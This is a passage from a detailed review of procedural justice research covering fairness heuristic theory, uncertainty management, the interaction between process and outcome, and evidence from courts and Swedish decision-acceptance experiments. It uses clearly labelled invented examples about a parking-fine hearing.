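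Following the same people over time helps to establish what came first, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. Someone whose parents taught him to respect authority may call the police fair one year and legitimate the next without either opinion affecting the other. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith removed such stable differences by comparing each person's views with his or her own usual views. They tested whether someone who finds the police fairer than he normally does will also find them more legitimate than he normally does at the next interview.

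The data came from seven rounds of interviews with 1,354 young offenders in Philadelphia and in Maricopa County, Arizona. In simple correlations, earlier fairness judgements predicted later legitimacy every time. After the adjustment, only two of twelve such effects were significant and positive, and one was significant and negative. In the reverse direction, from legitimacy to later fairness judgements, only one of twelve effects was significant. Most of the original association reflected lasting differences between people and the persistence of their earlier views. The Chicago panel study could have the same weakness, since it compared earlier and later answers without removing stable differences between people.

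This seriously challenges the link between fairness and legitimacy, but it only partly tests the relational model. The model is mainly about what people infer from their own treatment, whereas the fairness questions in the main analysis concerned how the police treated other people, including whether they let the respondent's acquaintances tell their story. The interviews were six months apart, so the method could miss an effect that faded sooner. A small association between fairness and legitimacy within the same interview did remain. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith add that these teenagers may have formed their opinions of the police before the study began.

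*The Process-Based Model of Policing Revisited* (2025) also surveyed 617 people three times, most of them living in high-crime areas of Baltimore. Earlier views of police fairness had little effect on whether people later felt obliged to obey. Between the second and third surveys, there was some sign of the reverse effect, with people who felt more obliged to obey later judging the police to be fairer. By contrast, Chan, Bradford and Stott (2023), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing*, combined 123 studies with about 201,000 participants and found that perceived fairness and legitimacy were correlated. Social identity statistically accounted for part of the correlation, as the relational model predicts. But pooling more surveys of the same kind cannot show what causes the correlation.

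In principle, experiments can test whether people's existing opinions of the police shape how fair they think officers are, because the researcher decides what treatment people see. Trinkner, Cohn and colleagues (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, gave participants in a long-running survey a short description (a vignette) of an encounter with the police. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith report that participants' earlier opinions of police legitimacy did not determine how fair they thought the officer was, which counts against Gibson's reading. However, people may judge a described encounter on its details but fall back on their general opinions when answering survey questions about the police as a whole.

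*Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025) used a vignette of a traffic stop with 2,003 American adults. Better treatment was associated with higher legitimacy but not with greater willingness to comply. The links to compliance were also weak in California. Even the legitimacy result is uncertain, because follow-up checks and participants' written explanations raised doubts about whether the vignette influenced participants only through the quality of treatment, as the theory requires.

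Tyler answered some of these criticisms in a 2017 reply that Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith summarise. He pointed to experiments in workplaces and simulated courtrooms that support the theory, and argued that nobody should expect one encounter with the police to change opinions that took a lifetime to form. This is a reasonable explanation for weak results in short experiments, including some police field trials, but it also means expecting less from a single fair encounter.

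In *Rebuilding trust between police & communities through procedural justice & reconciliation*, O'Brien and Tyler (2019) recommended that police forces combine real improvements in procedure with gestures of reconciliation that show a sincere wish to regain trust. If people read their treatment as evidence of their standing, as the relational model proposes, those who have long experienced discrimination will weigh one officer's courtesy against all their past experience, so courtesy alone might not be enough.

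## Do people use fair treatment as a clue to what they cannot see?

In the relational model, an officer's courtesy is evidence of a driver's standing. Lind later argued that people draw much wider conclusions from fair treatment. A driver usually can't tell whether the hearing officer is honest, or whether other people who parked on the same street paid the same fine. But she can see how he treats her, and may use that to guess at the rest. This is the central idea of fairness heuristic theory (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). It would explain why the litigants in federal arbitration relied so heavily on their view of the hearing when deciding whether to accept an award.

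### The steps of the theory

Cropanzano, Byrne and colleagues (2001), in *Moral Virtues, Fairness Heuristics, Social Entities, and Other Denizens of Organizational Justice*, describe the theory as a sequence. It starts from the risk that authorities may exploit or reject the people who cede control to them. Lind called this risk the fundamental social dilemma, and the relational model starts from it too. People therefore want to know whether an authority is trustworthy before they cede control, but they seldom have the facts and deal with too many authorities to investigate each one. So they quickly judge how fair the authority is, using whatever information comes first or is clearest, and use that judgement in place of the knowledge they lack.

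The judgement then affects how they interpret later events, such as whether they take a long delay as a sign of care or of contempt.

If people use fair treatment as a clue to what they cannot see, the importance of procedures would depend partly on timing and visibility. People usually go through a procedure before they learn the result, and they can watch it happen, but they often need to know what others received to judge the result. Cropanzano and colleagues think this explains why several earlier studies found that procedures counted for more than outcomes in overall judgements of fairness. If people learned the outcome first and could easily compare it with other people's, the outcome should count for more.

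If the risk of exploitation starts the sequence, procedures should matter more when the authority has more power. Van Dijke, de Cremer and Mayer (2010), in *The Role of Authority Power in Explaining Procedural Fairness*, found this in field research and a laboratory experiment, and trust in the authority explained the effect. But an instrumental account could predict the same result, just as it could predict the importance of trust in third parties.

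### Unknown pay and unknown motives

Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997) ran a better test in *How do I judge my outcome when I do not know*, varying both the procedure and whether participants knew what another person had received. Participants who did not know judged their own outcome more favourably after the fairer procedure. The procedure made much less difference to those who did know. Participants seem to have compared their outcome with the other person's when they could, and relied on the procedure only when they had no comparison.

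In 1998, Van den Bos, Henk Wilke and Lind applied the same logic to trust. The procedure affected people's reactions more when they had no information about whether the authority was trustworthy than when they had some.

These results are hard to explain if a fair procedure simply puts people in a good mood that spreads to everything they rate, because the mood should be much the same whether or not they know what someone else was paid. Another possible explanation is that learning someone else received more, or less, provokes a reaction strong enough to hide a smaller effect of the procedure. Participants might still have cared about the procedure as much as before, even though it no longer affected how they rated their pay.

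### What comes first

The theory also predicts that early information will outweigh late information. *Procedural and Distributive Justice* (van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke, 1997) reports two experiments that varied whether a procedure was accurate, whether its outcome was favourable, and which of these participants learned about first. Whichever they learned about first had more influence on their judgements of fairness, so the procedure did not inherently matter more than the outcome.

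Lind, Kray and Thompson (2001), in *Primacy Effects in Justice Judgments*, looked for the same pattern across three work periods with one supervisor. The supervisor let some participants explain themselves in every period and refused others that chance in one. An early refusal reduced perceived fairness and acceptance of the supervisor's authority more than a late one did, but only among participants whom the researchers had first led to identify with their work group.

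That exception fits the theory's starting point, since people who identify with a group have more to lose if it rejects them. It also fits the relational model. But it limits the claim that people keep their first impression, because people often deal with authorities who are strangers from groups that mean little to them.

Order effects are better evidence about how people judge fairness than about why they care about it. Someone who values fair hearings for their own sake could still form an opinion of a hearing too early and be slow to revise it.

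### Substituting one kind of fairness for another

If people fill gaps in this way, clear information about any kind of fairness should substitute for information about the others. Qin, Ren and colleagues (2014) tested this in China in *Fairness Heuristics and Substitutability Effects*. They distinguished the fairness of outcomes and of formal procedures from the fairness of personal treatment, which covers respect and adequate explanations. Organisational psychologists call fairness in personal treatment interactional justice.

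In their experiment, 137 employed university graduates imagined receiving an annual bonus. Each read one of six versions of the story. Every version gave clear information, good or bad, about one kind of fairness and left the other two vague. In the fair-procedure version, for example, employees could raise concerns about the evaluation and influence the result, and the evaluation used accurate information. The graduates then rated all three kinds of fairness on a five-point scale. Each cell of the table shows the average rating after the good version, followed by the average after the bad one.

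| Clear information about | Fairness of the bonus | Fairness of the procedure | Fairness of personal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bonus | 3.57, 2.20 | 2.97, 2.51 | 2.81, 2.15 |
| The procedure | 3.87, 3.20 | 3.45, 2.70 | 3.20, 2.45 |
| Personal treatment | 3.64, 2.93 | 2.97, 2.59 | 3.37, 2.24 |

All the differences between the good and bad versions were statistically significant, including the six on matters the story left vague. Graduates who read that the evaluation was accurate and open to challenge thought better of the supervisor's manners, even though they knew nothing about them. Graduates also drew conclusions about the procedure from its result, since a large bonus made the procedure seem fairer.

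Many of these inferences are reasonable. An accurate evaluation is more likely to give people the bonus they deserve, and a supervisor who abuses an employee may also give that employee a low rating. The graduates could have reached the same conclusions by careful reasoning rather than by a shortcut. The experiment had no version in which all three kinds of fairness were clear, so it can't show that people stop making such inferences once they have direct information.

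Qin and colleagues tested that point by asking 242 students how clear their information about their scholarships was and, two weeks later, how fair everything had been. Among the 26 students who had clear information only about the procedure, the coefficient linking ratings of the procedure's fairness to ratings of the outcome's fairness was .70. Among the 56 who had clear information about everything, it was .30. The theory predicts this pattern, but only two of the six such comparisons were statistically significant, and some groups had just 16 members.

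A larger survey of 2,232 factory workers found a much smaller effect. Qin and colleagues used age as a rough indicator of how much workers knew about pay, because younger workers in a separate sample had reported clearer information. Personal treatment was more closely linked to the perceived fairness of pay among older workers (.71) than among younger ones (.60). But this difference explained only another 0.4% of the variation in perceived fairness.

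### From missing facts to personal doubt

The uncertainty in these studies concerns facts, such as what a colleague earns. Van den Bos and Lind widened the claim in two articles, *Uncertainty management by means of fairness judgments* (2002) and *When fairness works* (2002). In their uncertainty management theory, fairness also helps people cope with personal uncertainty, which is doubt about themselves or their view of the world. This doubt can be unrelated to the authority, so a driver who fears she is about to lose her job should react more strongly to how the hearing officer treats her, even though he has no say over her job.

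Here the hearing gives the driver no information about whether she will keep her job, so she can't be using it as evidence of that. Fair treatment would instead reassure her, perhaps by making the world seem more orderly, and she would still value it for something it does for her.

Van den Bos (2001), in *Uncertainty management*, tested the wider theory in three experiments. The fairness of a procedure had a stronger effect on how participants felt about their treatment if they had first answered two questions about their thoughts and feelings of being uncertain. Van den Bos and Miedema (2000), in *Toward understanding why fairness matters*, had already run three similar experiments on the fear of death, which they regarded as a basic form of uncertainty. Asking people to think about their own death also strengthened the effect of fair procedures.

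Questions about uncertainty or death may upset people, and being upset might by itself make them react more strongly. De Cremer and van Hiel (2008), in *Procedural justice effects on self-esteem under certainty versus uncertainty emotions*, reduced this problem by comparing two unpleasant emotions. Fear, unlike disgust, usually comes with uncertainty about what will happen. Among 147 students, a fair procedure raised self-esteem more in those who had recalled a frightening experience than in those who had recalled a disgusting one. This difference appeared only when students relived the experience through their own eyes instead of watching themselves from a distance.

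How people respond to fair treatment also seems to depend on what they are uncertain about. In one experiment in *Being uncertain about what?* (2008), participants who felt uncertain in general thought the procedure fairer when they had a say than when the researchers denied them one. Participants who were unsure whether they belonged to the group identified more strongly with it when they had a say. So the relational model and uncertainty management theory may both be right, each describing a different response.

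### Is it really a shortcut?

*Beyond Procedure's Content* (Greifeneder, Müller and colleagues, 2011) complicates the idea that uncertain people rely on whatever clue is most available. The researchers asked German students to list either two or four unfair features of the national system for allocating university places. Students who listed four found the task harder and rated the system as fairer than those who listed two. They apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the system had few unfair features. Other students, who only read the lists, rated the system as less fair when the list was longer. The experiment had fewer than 50 participants.

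Relying on how easily examples come to mind is clearly a mental shortcut. In further experiments, Greifeneder and colleagues found that people relied on it mainly when they felt sure of themselves. The researchers suggest that personal uncertainty makes fairness matter more to people, so they examine the facts of the procedure more carefully.

This is evidence that people don't always rely on fairness hastily. They may still use it as a substitute for missing facts, since someone can weigh a substitute carefully. Missing information may lead people to infer what they don't know, while self-doubt makes them think harder about the information they have.

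### How well have the uncertainty findings held up?

The uncertainty experiments of 2001 and the mortality experiments of 2000 don't appear to have had direct, preregistered replications. The closest support comes from studies that test the same idea by other means. *Real personal uncertainty induced by means of task-related feedback* reports two experiments that made participants uncertain by giving them feedback on a task, without asking them to imagine anything. In both, being given or refused a say then had a stronger effect on how fair participants judged the procedure to be. Most of the change came from people who had no say, which suggests that uncertainty mainly makes a refusal seem less fair.

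There is more reason to doubt the mortality experiments. They borrow their method from terror management theory, which holds that people defend their culture's values more strongly after a reminder of death. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) repeated a classic 1994 experiment on this effect with over 2,000 participants in 21 laboratories, some of which had help from the original researchers. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, which is consistent with no effect.

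*A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the data under many different assumptions, and most of the analyses favoured no effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two further experiments, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, that also did not find that reminders of death increase patriotism.

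None of these studies measured reactions to a procedure, so they don't directly contradict van den Bos and Miedema. The reminders may also partly work, since Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, confirmed with 3,447 participants in 11 countries that they bring thoughts of death to mind. It is doubtful that those thoughts then change people's attitudes, and van den Bos and Miedema's explanation depends on a similar effect. Their prediction is also harder to test than the classic one, because showing that a reminder changes the size of another effect generally takes a larger sample than showing that an effect exists. Until someone repeats their experiments on a large scale, they add little to the case for uncertainty management theory.

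The failure matters less for van den Bos's questions about uncertainty, which did not mention death. But those questions are also a form of priming, in which a brief prompt is supposed to influence a later, unrelated judgement. Hulst, van den Bos and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *On Why Procedural Justice Matters in Court Hearings* that the robustness of priming effects has been questioned in recent debates. The experiments on unknown pay and untested authorities don't depend on priming. They changed what participants knew about the situation they were judging, so the narrower theory of missing information has firmer support than the wider theory of personal doubt.

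### What should happen when people can see everything?

Suppose the city publishes every parking fine with photographs and reasons, along with an independent audit of each hearing officer's decisions. The driver can now check whether others paid the same amount and whether the officer is biased. If she valued a careful hearing only as a clue to these things, she should stop caring about it. If she also valued it for other reasons, she should still care about it, but less than before.

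Seven studies by Cooney, Gilbert and Wilson fit this prediction (abstract reproduced in Bownds, 2016, *When fairness matters less than we expect*). People who divided money between two others consistently overestimated how much a fair procedure would affect the recipients' happiness. Differences in fairness were more noticeable before an allocation than after it. This seems to conflict with Tyler, Huo and Lind's finding that treatment matters more to people after a dispute than when they choose a procedure. One possible reason for the difference is that people can easily evaluate a sum of money once it arrives, but may never be sure whether a dispute ended as it should have. Another possible reason is that deciding who gets more money involves little of the personal treatment that Tyler and colleagues measured.

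An experimenter who wants to know whether people value fair procedure for its own sake, and not only as a clue, would have to tell them what everyone received, what each person deserved and what the authority's motives were. The experimenter would check that they believed this before varying the procedure, and should then ask which procedure they would prefer, knowing all this, rather than how they rate the outcome. A driver who values being heard for its own sake can accept that her fine was correct and still object that nobody listened to her, so her rating of the fine need not change.

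If the driver still preferred the hearing, she could not just be using it as a clue to outcomes and motives, but she might be reading it as a sign of her standing or taking comfort from it. The experimenter would need to establish her standing separately, for example by having the group make clear that it values her whichever procedure it uses, and to measure how secure she feels. She might also prefer the hearing out of habit, because in her experience careful hearings have usually accompanied good decisions. If so, her preference should fade after many rounds in which she learns nothing new from the procedure, whereas a preference for fair treatment in itself should persist.

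## Does fair process matter more to people who lose?

Most of the studies described so far estimate a single effect of fair procedure for winners and losers alike. But a driver may mind an officer's rudeness much more if she has to pay a fine than if he cancels it. In their 1996 review, Brockner and Wiesenfeld gathered evidence that the effect of a procedure depends on the outcome in this way.

### The usual pattern

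Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review covers 45 independent samples. They included a study if its researchers had tested for an interaction between process and outcome, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Some studies were laboratory experiments, and others were surveys of groups such as litigants, laid-off workers and bank staff.

Most often, process mattered most when outcomes were poor, and outcomes mattered most when the process was unfair. People who got a bad result from an unfair process reacted especially badly. In one study, a financial company banned smoking at work, which was hardest on heavy smokers. Among its 732 clerical employees, a thorough and considerate explanation affected heavy smokers' reactions to the ban more than other employees' reactions.

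A simple equation describes the pattern:

R = a + bO + cP + dOP

Suppose R = a + bO + cP + dOP, where R is a person's reaction, such as a rating of the hearing officer. O is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, and P is 1 for a fair procedure and 0 for an unfair one. A fair procedure then raises R by c among people who lose and by c + d among people who win. A good outcome raises R by b after an unfair procedure and by b + d after a fair one. If d is negative, a fair procedure raises R more among people who lose, and a good outcome raises R more after an unfair procedure.

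These invented averages show how it works, with drivers rating the officer from 1 to 9:

| Invented ratings | Unfair hearing | Fair hearing | Effect of a fair hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine upheld | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Fine cancelled | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Effect of cancelling the fine | 4 | 2 | |

Here a is 2, b is 4 and c is 3. Without an interaction, drivers who got a fair hearing and had their fine cancelled would give a rating of 9. They give 7, so d is −2.

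Brockner and Wiesenfeld treat outcome favourability and outcome fairness as one variable, because process mattered more after a bad outcome on either measure and people tend to think that good results are fair. We therefore can't tell from their review whether process matters more to people who lose or to people who are wronged. Taylor and colleagues (1987) separated the two in a small experiment that denied all 40 participants a promotion, some deservedly and some not, using either appropriate or capricious criteria. Process mattered more to those who hadn't deserved to lose, which suggests that an undeserved result can have this effect without any difference in favourability.

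### How much does the review prove?

Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review shows that many researchers found the pattern, but not how large it usually is. The two reviewers did not do a meta-analysis, which would have pooled the results into an average effect, because they thought the reactions studied, which ranged from commitment to an employer to theft, were too varied to combine. They also thought that sorting the reactions into similar groups would leave few studies in each.

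It is also hard to tell how often researchers looked for the pattern and failed to find it, because the main table lists only studies with a significant interaction on at least one major measure. A footnote gives examples of the rest, including five studies with no significant interaction on their main measures and three with some result in the opposite direction. Two of the five, the business espionage trial and the 1980 experiment with wrongly accused students, helped establish the effect of procedure but did not find clear evidence that it differed between winners and losers.

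A study could qualify for the table with one significant result among many tests. Linda Treviño's survey of 79 employees whose supervisors had disciplined them tested 18 interactions, of which five were significant. If none of the 18 interactions were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 60%. Five is more than chance would normally produce, but the thirteen nonsignificant results are evidence too.

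Many researchers never tested whether procedure and outcome interact. Folger and Konovsky (1989), in *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to Pay Raise Decisions*, surveyed 217 factory employees about their latest raise. The fairness of the raise better predicted satisfaction with pay, while the fairness of the procedure better predicted trust in the supervisor and commitment to the company. Brockner and Wiesenfeld list this among the studies that looked only at the separate effects of procedure and outcome. Readers can't tell from such reports whether procedure mattered more to the employees who got poor raises.

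Still, selective reporting is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Chance alone would produce as many interactions in the opposite direction, and Brockner and Wiesenfeld found few of these except where people were evaluating themselves. Some of their data were also unpublished, so journals had not yet filtered out disappointing results. The pattern is probably real in many settings, but it is less regular than it looks in the table.

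### Could the rating scale create the pattern?

Even if an interaction appears consistently in people's answers, it may not exist in their feelings, because a questionnaire limits how strongly they can respond. In the next table, also invented, the first and third rows show the ratings drivers would like to give, but the scale runs only from 1 to 9.

| Invented ratings | Upheld, unfair hearing | Upheld, fair hearing | Cancelled, unfair hearing | Cancelled, fair hearing |
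|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings without an interaction | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Answers on the scale | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Feelings with an interaction | −1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Answers on the scale | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

In the first pair of rows, a fair hearing improves everyone's feelings by 3, but winners' measured gain is only 1 because their feelings after a fair hearing are above the top of the scale. In the second pair, a fair hearing improves losers' feelings by 4 and winners' by 2, but the measured gain is 2 for both groups because losers' feelings without a fair hearing are below the bottom of the scale.

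Brockner and Wiesenfeld considered whether winners' ratings were already too high for a fair procedure to raise them. On one measure in LaTour's trial experiment, winners gave an average of 8.83 out of 9 even after the less fair procedure, while losers gave 1.45, so a fairer procedure could hardly raise the winners' ratings. But such high averages were rare in the studies they reviewed, and LaTour found the same interaction on other measures where winners averaged as low as 5.25.

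This answer applies to people at the top of the scale, but the points on a scale may also be unevenly spaced. If moving a driver from 6 to 7 takes as much improvement in feeling as moving one from 2 to 5, the ratings in the first invented table reflect no interaction in feelings.

Uneven spacing can't explain an interaction in which an effect changes direction. Folger, Rosenfield and Hays (1978) found one when they asked 50 women students to work overtime on a task. Better pay went with more interest in the task afterwards among students who had no choice, but with less interest among those who had chosen to stay, perhaps because they began to think they were working for the money. However, the study measured interest in a task, not people's opinion of an authority.

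### Underpayment and theft

Researchers can also avoid the problem of rating scales by measuring behaviour. In *Stealing in the Name of Justice* (1993), Greenberg had 102 undergraduates do a clerical task and paid some of them less than they had earned. He varied whether the payment was based on valid information and how sensitively the experimenter told students about it. He then measured how much money they took that was not theirs.

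Students stole the most when they were underpaid and the procedure was unfair. The effect of pay on theft depended on both the validity of the information and the experimenter's sensitivity. The effect of sensitivity is more surprising, because a considerate manner did not replace any of the missing money.

But theft also can't fall below zero, and students with correct pay had little reason to steal. Courtesy might therefore have reduced resentment equally in both groups but prevented theft only among the underpaid. Greenberg also asked students to rate the fairness of the pay, the procedure and their treatment, and Brockner and Wiesenfeld list no interaction on any of these ratings.

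Whether people steal depends on more than resentment. According to Ohio State University's *Nearly any employee may be willing to steal from their companies*, Greenberg later found that people's moral development and ethics programmes at work strongly affected whether underpaid people took money they believed was the company's. The 1993 experiment is good evidence that fair treatment can restrain people with a grievance about pay, but weaker evidence that the same treatment matters less to people without one.

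### Four explanations

Brockner and Wiesenfeld discuss four explanations of the pattern. In all four, people try to make sense of bad or unexpected events, much as uncertain people look for clues. The explanations differ in what a person who has lost is trying to work out.

Robert Folger's referent cognitions theory holds that people resent a result when they can easily imagine a better one and the procedure gives them no good reason for what they got. If an officer ignores a driver's photographs, the driver can easily imagine him looking at them and cancelling the fine. The theory predicts that people with the same result will resent it to different degrees, depending on the result they imagine. Folger and Martin (1986) tested this by changing the rules of a task so that all 160 participants did badly. The angriest were those who believed they would have succeeded under the old rules and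 heard no good explanation for the change. But the theory is about anger at the person responsible, so it explains less well why the pattern also appears when people rate the outcome itself.

On an attributional account, people look for the cause of a bad result and blame the procedure if they find a flaw in it. Lind and Lissak (1985) put 120 students through a simulated trial in which the judge was sometimes friendly with the opposing lawyer. The verdict affected the students' satisfaction with the procedure more when the two were friendly. Losers could blame the friendship for the verdict, while winners had won in spite of it. If this explanation is right, only features of the procedure that might have caused the result should interact with it. Greenberg's finding about sensitivity is therefore a problem, because the way an experimenter announces a payment doesn't determine its size. The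 account also fits best when people learn the result first, yet van den Bos and colleagues found the pattern whether people learned about the result or the procedure first.

The self-interest explanation is that a fair procedure suggests later decisions will be better and more predictable, so people can accept losing this time. Schaubroeck, May and Brown (1994) studied a manufacturing plant during a year-long pay freeze. Some employees attended workshops where they learned that managers had considered their concerns and applied the freeze impartially. Financial hardship was unrelated to trust in the company among these employees, but strongly related to it among the rest. If self-interest explains the pattern, it should disappear when people will never deal with the authority again. The pattern appeared in many experiments that were single encounters with a stranger, so self-interest can't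 be the only cause.

The group-value model, the earlier form of the relational model, suggests that people who feel respected are secure enough in their standing to accept a loss. Those whom the authority treats unfairly may come to see the relationship as a business deal, in which money matters most. Brockner and Wiesenfeld expect this explanation to work best for people who are not preoccupied with their economic needs, because people short of money will care about the result however respectfully the authority treats them.

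Few of the studies had tested one explanation against another. None of the four explanations depends on people valuing fair process purely for its own sake, since even in the group-value model it matters as a sign of a person's standing in the group. But the pattern doesn't rule this out, because someone who values fair process for its own sake might still complain less about a bad procedure after a win.

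### When the pattern reverses

A fair procedure can make a bad result harder to take when the result reflects on the person. Schroth and Shah (1993) gave 61 students a test of their managerial potential and told them that the evaluation method was either fair or unfair. Students told they had done well had higher self-esteem than those told they had done badly, and the gap was much larger when the method was described as fair. Gilliland (1994) found a similar pattern among 270 students applying for a real temporary job. Whether they got the job affected their confidence in their ability more when the selection test resembled the work.

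Schroth and Shah suggested that a fair procedure makes people take more responsibility for their results. A candidate who fails a careful test can't blame the test as easily as she could a careless one, so she has to consider that she may lack the ability. Brockner and Wiesenfeld regarded this explanation as plausible but untested. A larger gap between how people felt after success and after failure could also mean that success felt better after a fair test, rather than that failure felt worse.

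Schroth and Shah's result seems to conflict with the relational model, in which fair treatment supports self-esteem. The two can be reconciled if different features of a procedure have different effects. A candidate who fails an accurate test learns something unwelcome about her ability, but a courteous examiner shows her that she is still worthy of respect. Brockner and Wiesenfeld therefore thought that Schroth and Shah might have gotten a different result if they had varied courtesy instead of the quality of the evaluation.

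The other reversal depends on trust. In three studies reported in *Trust in Decision-Making Authorities Dictates the Form of the Interactive Relationship*, Bianchi and colleagues (2015) found that people who trusted the authority showed the usual "low-low" pattern, reacting especially badly to a poor outcome from an unfair procedure. People who did not trust the authority showed a "high-high" pattern, reacting especially well to a good outcome from a fair procedure. An earlier version of this work, by Brockner, Bianchi, Van den Bos and others, reported the same result in five studies of employees' trust in management.

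They argue that people interpret how an authority treats them in light of what they expect from it. A driver who trusts the city can excuse a rude officer or an unwelcome fine, but not both. A driver who distrusts the city can dismiss a fair hearing or a cancelled fine alone as luck or show, and needs both before she thinks better of the officer. Her ratings might be 2 after an unfair hearing and an upheld fine, 3 if only the hearing or only the result is good, and 6 if both are. With these invented figures, a fair hearing raises her rating by 1 point if she loses and 3 if she wins, so d is +2.

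Among people who distrust an authority, fair process can matter more to those who win than to those who lose. In a sample that also includes people who trust the authority, the opposite pattern among them could cancel this out, which might explain some of the studies that found no interaction between process and outcome.

### Evidence from real courts

Brockner later reported that researchers had found the usual pattern in new settings and with new measures. In one of the tests most relevant to the driver, *How Litigants in Dutch Courtrooms Come to Trust Judges*, Grootelaar and van den Bos (2018) gave questionnaires to 483 litigants before and after their hearings. Some were appealing against motoring fines, which started at €23 for illegal parking. Others faced minor criminal charges or were contesting decisions by public bodies, mostly about benefits.

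The test of whether fair process mattered more to people with worse results used the 241 litigants who knew their result and had answered all the relevant questions. Each additional point of perceived procedural fairness on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.75 more points of trust in the judge among litigants with relatively unfavourable results, and 0.51 more among those with relatively favourable results. Fair process therefore mattered to both groups, and somewhat more to those who had done badly.

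The interaction was small, explaining about 1% of the variation in trust. Perceived fairness and the result together explained about 63% without it. It also varied by type of case:

| Litigants | Trust per point of fairness, unfavourable result | Trust per point of fairness, favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| All with a known result | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Motoring fines only | 0.80 | 0.20 |

In the criminal cases, Grootelaar and van den Bos found no significant interaction between perceived fairness and outcome. Too few people in the administrative cases had received their result for a reliable test. The researchers suggest that a fine is easy to understand, but a sentence that combines fines, community service and prison is harder to assess, so defendants rely on how the judge treated them whatever the sentence. The criminal cases also mattered more to the people involved, and the study can't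 separate the two explanations.

Like the surveys of legitimacy, this study can't establish what caused what, and some of its questions overlapped. To measure trust, litigants were asked whether they were confident that the judge had made the right decision, and to measure their view of the result, they were asked whether they agreed with the decision. Their view of the procedure may also have depended on the result. In the administrative cases, where the judgment usually arrived six weeks later, the average rating of procedural fairness fell from 5.81 before people knew the result to 5.45 afterwards.

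Larger reviews have not settled how big the interaction usually is. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) carried out a meta-analysis three times the size of the largest earlier one, but they were testing whether social exchange and emotion explain the links between fairness and behaviour at work. A pooled correlation between fair process and job performance combines people with good and bad outcomes, so a meta-analysis estimating the size of the interaction would need separate results for each group, or the interaction itself, from every study.

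### What "independent of outcomes" can mean

Researchers often say that procedures affect people independently of outcomes. This can mean that changing the procedure changes how people react even when the result stays the same, which experiments since the 1970s support. It can also mean that the procedure's effect is equally large whatever the result, which would require d to be zero. The evidence for the interaction counts against this second claim, although the Dutch figures suggest that the effect may vary only slightly with the result.

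Because of this difference, any single estimate of how much fair process matters depends on how many people won. In the first invented table, a fair hearing is worth 3 points to drivers who lose and 1 point to drivers who win. If half the drivers win, the average effect is 2 points. If nine in ten win, it is 1.2, and if one in ten wins, it is 2.8. Two researchers could study the same hearing officer in different months and disagree about how much his fairness matters, only because he cancelled more fines in one month than in the other.

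In most studies, a fair procedure reduced the effect of the outcome without removing it, and Brockner and Wiesenfeld expected it to give little protection when the loss was severe enough. In the invented example, the driver who loses after a fair hearing rates the officer 5, still below the 6 from a driver who was treated unfairly but let off. Brockner and Wiesenfeld warn against concluding that the outcome is unimportant when the procedure is fair. An authority that has to disappoint people may find that conclusion convenient, since an explanation and a polite hearing are easier to provide than a better outcome.

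## When does the result override the process?

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) tested whether better procedures make people more willing to accept policy decisions, which affect many people at once. It found that the result mattered far more than the procedure, so a good procedure may not make up for a disappointing decision in the way an authority might hope.

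### Twenty-eight Swedish experiments

In 18 of the 27 main experiments, participants imagined a decision that would affect them, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools, and said which outcome they wanted. They then read what had been decided and by whom, for example experts, elected politicians or voters in a referendum. The other nine took place in real school classes. The researchers gave the classes an average of about $290 each, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and randomly varied how each class decided.

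Most participants were aged 16 to 19, but some experiments used teachers, university students or travellers at Gothenburg's central station. In a 28th experiment, a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults answered questions about a local ban on begging, decided by referendum or by the council. In every experiment, participants rated how fair the decision-making had been and how willing they were to accept the decision.

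The table shows how much acceptance rose when participants got the decision they wanted, and when the procedure was the one researchers expected to seem fairer. An effect of .10 is a tenth of the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers. The first two rows are simple averages of the published estimates.

| Experiments | Effect of a favourable decision | Effect of the procedure |
|---|---|---|
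| 18 with imagined decisions | .39 | .05 |
| 9 in school classes | .21 | .02 |
| Ban on begging | .42 | .02 |

Esaiasson and colleagues found that a favourable decision significantly increased acceptance in all 27 of their main experiments, while the procedure did so in seven. They describe the effect of a favourable decision as about twice that of the procedure, but a twofold difference is close to the smallest gap in their results. Averaged over the 27 experiments, the effect was .33 for a favourable decision and .04 for the procedure.

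The procedure had so little effect because it has to change perceived fairness, which then has to change acceptance. Among the 312 travellers in the first experiment, a referendum raised perceived fairness by .285 compared with a decision by experts, and each unit of perceived fairness was associated with .378 more acceptance. The expected gain in acceptance was therefore only .108 (.285 × .378). Surveys of defendants or citizens usually measure only the relationship between perceived fairness and acceptance, which was significant in all 27 experiments, so they can make procedures look more powerful than they are. Similarly, when experts decided how to spend a class's money, giving the students a voice by letting them discuss the matter first raised perceived fairness by .166 but acceptance by only .015.

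An online experiment before the 2011 state election in Rhineland-Palatinate, Germany, also found that acceptance of a decision did not vary overall with how it was made. But voters wanted more direct control when their core interests were at stake.

However, these experiments mostly compared procedures that a reasonable person could defend. A student may prefer a referendum to a panel of experts without thinking that the experts cheated. In one classroom experiment, the researchers cheated by making some classes vote again when the first vote went against the side the researchers favoured. A fair vote raised acceptance by .135, the largest effect of procedure in any of the classroom experiments, but a favourable result raised it more, by .249. None of the experiments varied whether an official treated participants with respect, which is central to the relational model, so they are weak evidence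 about how a driver would react to a rude hearing officer.

### When people know the right answer

Linda Skitka, a social psychologist, studied people who believe that morality requires a particular result, a belief she calls a moral mandate. She proposed that these people judge a decision mainly by whether it produces that result.

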